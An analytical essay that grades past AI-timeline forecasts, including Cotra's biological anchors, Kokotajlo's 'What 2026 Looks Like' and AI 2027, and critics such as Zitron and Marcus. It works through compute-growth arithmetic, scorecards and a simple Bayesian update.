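Algorithmic efficiency improves when researchers get the same performance from less computation. The forecast date is the year when effective compute reaches the requirement.

For example, Cotra thought there was about an even chance that 10³⁵ operations would be enough to train transformative AI, 10¹² times what GPT-3 used. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold each year from 2020, closing that gap takes log(10¹²) ÷ log(3.6), or about 22 years, which gives 2042. Her full model gave a later date because it assumed growth would slow.

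Cotra's biological anchors report put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 explainer on Astral Codex Ten. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median from about 2050 (rounded from 2052) to about 2040.

### Which assumption was wrong

Alexander revisited the model in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He relied on John Crox's report card, which compared the model's assumptions with newer data and projections from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. But she expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%. She also ignored the possibility that companies would run training for longer. Effective compute therefore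 grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast.

The simple calculation above shows how much each error mattered.

| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Gap closes in about |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
| Correct only the growth in computation | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| Correct only algorithmic efficiency | 8.3-fold | 2033 |
| Correct both | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

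Cotra based her figure for algorithms mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She reduced this figure because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow, easily measured task than on a transformative one. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones. Using the full 68% would have moved the date in the table only to about 2038, so her reduction was just part of the problem. She had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

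Alexander calls the model impressive because correcting two numbers gives a date close to what many forecasters now expect. Crox's corrected date is 2030, though it comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. But agreement with current opinion does not test the model. The data have refuted Cotra's growth rates, while her estimate of how much computation transformative AI needs remains untested. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating this requirement was always the hard part.

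The model was also too confident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. One reason, as the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn had pointed out, was that it used single values instead of ranges for important quantities such as algorithmic progress.

Some critics suspect that Cotra started from her conclusion and would have adjusted another number if this one had made the date sound too extreme. Alexander doubts it, because she had only one suitable study of algorithms to use. But the model left its users a lot of freedom. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, says that he changed the values he disagreed with in her spreadsheet at the time and got a median of about 2030.

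### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole biological anchors method. He argued that the resources a brain uses are a poor guide to what an AI needs unless one knows how each turns resources into thought. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year computers reach 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant.

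Yudkowsky supported this with a reference class of earlier forecasts based on biology. In his account, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with brains in 1988 and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, and Ray Kurzweil later made a similar comparison. Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's law", a joke that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Astral Codex Ten lists one forecast each by Moravec and Kurzweil as 22 years ahead, and one by the writer Vernor Vinge as 30. Cotra's median was also 30 years ahead.

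Critics said that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. Paul Christiano pointed out that Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain's computing power before 2010, and a $1,000 computer to match it by 2030. The relevant section of Moravec's book is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. If the critics are right, the first case in the reference class has not failed yet, which matters a great deal because the class has so few cases.

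The researcher Carl Shulman replied that computation deserves the most attention because it has grown far more than the number of people working on AI, and has probably driven more of the progress. Christiano described chess experiments that test this idea. Modern algorithms would have cut the spending on computation needed to win the 1995 world computer chess championship about 50-fold, and modern hardware would have cut it more than 1,000-fold. But algorithms mattered more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because old programs gain little from extra computation. The value of better algorithms therefore depends on how hard the task is, and the same point undermined Cotra's estimate.

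Another defence is that the method was meant to set limits on when transformative AI might arrive, not to give an exact date. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for this purpose. The claim that transformative AI will probably arrive this century could still be true if the estimated date were wrong by twenty years, but it is much weaker than a claim about a specific date, and nobody can check it yet.

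Yudkowsky's record on this question is mixed. By early 2026, AI had improved mainly through more computation and steady improvements to existing methods, as Cotra assumed, and Alexander saw no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive before 2050 whether or not new methods appeared, and most forecasters now agree with him about the date. His forecasts are hard to score because he gave few numbers, apart from a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030.

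### A history of 2026 written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. Each year was his best guess at what would follow from the one before.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims from the first three years.

| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
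|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The overall share was 54%, a good result for such a detailed story, though the claims vary in difficulty and have no probabilities attached.

Collier (2026) went through the rest of the story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had predicted training runs costing more than $100 million, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and American restrictions on selling chips to China, which came two years earlier than he predicted. For 2025 he expected developers to focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work for longer, in groups he called "bureaucracies". This closely resembles what developers now call agents.

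His misses were mostly about society and industry. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He also expected AI propaganda to divide people so badly that American political groups would be using separate versions of the internet by 2026. He now says he was probably wrong, though he thinks the effect of AI propaganda is hard to measure. Like the older forecasters in Wise's study, he was better at predicting the technology than its effects.

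The story is well known partly because so much of it came true, which is a selection effect. Other people may have written detailed stories in 2021 that everyone has forgotten.

### *AI 2027* and its graders

Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), became famous before anyone could check its predictions. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. AI agents improve gradually through 2026, take over AI research in 2027 and, within months, surpass people at every task. *AI 2027* predicts that the impact of superhuman AI will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

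Its claims are specific enough to check, and the table includes failures as well as successes.

| Claim in the scenario | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| Leading company's revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year | End of 2025 | About $20 billion |
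| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | 0 to 2 months ahead of its American rivals |
| China starts to nationalise AI research | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About four months behind on one index |
| Leading company secure against top criminal hackers | Mid-2026 | Not achieved, in the forecasters' own view |
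| American stock market up 30% | 2026 | Can be checked at the end of December |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed its own forecasts. For each numerical prediction, it compared the actual speed of change with the speed in the scenario. SWE-bench scores, for example, rose by 2.5 percentage points from 72%, about a fifth of the predicted 13-point gain. Overall, the group put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A plain average of the 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the group averaged by category, which made its record look worse.

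They also used the pace to calculate new dates. The scenario begins in April 2025, and its rapid phase runs through 2027, 21 to 33 months later. Dividing those months by the pace of 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check in autumn 2025, was more favourable and put progress only about a month behind. In August 2026 the forecasters graded themselves again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and raised their estimate of progress to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. But they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, which had done poorly, so part of the rise may come from the change in which predictions were graded. Their largest error was about how much the public would care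 about AI, since the survey they used showed no increase.

### The step that has not come due

AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores to forecast 2025 and 2026. Its forecast for 2027 assumes that AI will speed up AI research enough to make those trends steeper. The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can therefore be accurate even if that speed-up never happens.

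AI progress can match a forecast closely until just before the forecast curves sharply upwards. In February 2026, METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task AI can complete with 80% reliability, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from AI 2027's model. But that path steepens sharply and reaches 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. The horizon was only about 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made its forecasts in 2026, so reaching 120 hours by December would have required more than six doublings in about eight months.

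The most important quantity, how much AI speeds up its own development, was the scenario's weakest result in the February grading, at about 17% of the predicted pace. The forecasters say this is mainly because they overestimated the starting level, and that growth since then has been closer to what they expected.

By August they preferred to forecast from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In their simplest model, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was then 2, that the part above 1 would double every five months, and that AI could replace a leading company's programmers once the uplift reached 20. On those estimates, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

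The inputs are very uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put their uplift at a factor of 4 in April 2026, while a METR study found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low. The table shows the effect of a lower starting point and of a longer doubling time, a figure invented for comparison.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
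| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 10 months | Early 2030 |
| 1.2 | 10 months | Early 2032 |

Kokotajlo was struck that this method, another based on revenue and a third based on time horizons all gave him nearly the same date. But the three forecasts are not independent, because he chose the inputs for all of them, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced such choices.

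Replacing programmers would also not complete the scenario, because AI would still have to choose and interpret experiments.

*AI 2027* should be scored as an uncertain forecast. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. One of them commented on *My AI Predictions for 2027* that the scenario was roughly his 80th percentile for speed, so he gave about a 20% chance to events moving at least that fast. If events move more slowly, a 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04. The group's latest forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so a missed date will not count against them if a government slows AI down.

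### The sceptics' record

Ed Zitron is a widely read critic of the AI industry. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu applied a method similar to the one he had used on futurists. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without telling it to favour right or wrong ones, then read the original posts and dropped claims that no outcome could refute. He concluded that Zitron had been wrong about almost everything that could be checked.

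Zitron said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company" and that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. In 2025, revenue rose by 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft. He said Google's chief executive should lose his job for forecasting 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot by the end of the year, but Gemini reached 750 million. He implied that the coding company Cursor could not find a buyer even at $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion.

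Luu defended Zitron against one charge, a Reddit user's claim that he had wrongly predicted OpenAI's collapse. Zitron had written that the company would either collapse or raise much more money, and it raised the money. Luu still gave him no credit for the prediction, because nearly any company that loses money must do one or the other.

The review has limits. The "dying" prediction has no date, so a strict scorer would reject it, though the claim about growth is easier to test. Zitron gave no probabilities, and Luu inferred extreme confidence from his language. Luu also wrote the review while tired and expected it to contain errors. Correcting for these problems could not plausibly make Zitron's record good.

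Zitron's newer claims are harder to check. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* quotes him saying that large language models are "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry" without the "insane financialization". Revenue above $30 billion would not refute this claim, because he can decide what counts as financialization.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, who dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction, has made more precise forecasts. In March 2024 he predicted that 2024 would bring no GPT-5, or a disappointing one, and no reliable fix for AI hallucinations. He was right about both. His 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" now looks wrong, although its title gave no date.

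In 2022 Marcus also offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on what AI would be able to do in 2029, but Musk did not accept. Marcus would lose if AI could do at least three of five things: explain a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn any published proof into a form a computer can check.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) lists what a sceptic expects by the end of 2027. It predicts that AI will not outperform most programmers or greatly speed up software projects, which remains open. It also predicts that AI still won't produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. The mathematical results of 2026 already make that look wrong, unless mathematics doesn't count. The *AI 2027* author who commented on the list had said this was also his median expectation, so one of the best-known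 optimists about the speed of AI progress seems to have made the same mistake.

Optimists have also made short-range forecasts that proved wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%. Forecasters in a survey that year expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, and the result was 81%.

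### What early accuracy says about the open claims

Zitron's failed forecasts don't necessarily support *AI 2027*, because both could be wrong. Suppose someone starts with three hypotheses about AI after 2024: it stalls, it improves steadily, or it improves steadily at first and then explosively. Two years of rapid progress would change their probabilities as follows (the starting numbers are invented).

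| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of rapid progress in 2025–26 | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 30% | 5% | 3% |
| Steady progress | 60% | 60% | 81% |
| Steady, then explosive | 10% | 70% | 16% |

The evidence nearly rules out a stall, but most of the probability taken from a stall moves to steady progress. The likelihood ratio between the two remaining hypotheses is only 0.7 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.2. People who consider AI a normal technology also expected it to keep improving, so the early record is only weak evidence against their view.

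Kokotajlo's record may justify somewhat more trust than this calculation suggests, because it is also evidence about his judgement. He foresaw several developments that few others were discussing in 2021. But he told Collier that *AI 2027* involves more technological changes than his first story did, including entirely new designs and AI that learns continuously, and that these should make prediction harder. The two scenarios also share an author and a method, so they are not independent tests.

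Measurements of how much AI speeds up research would be better evidence. But in February 2026 the AI Futures Project expected that even at the end of that year it would be hard to tell with high confidence whether the rapid phase would begin in 2027.
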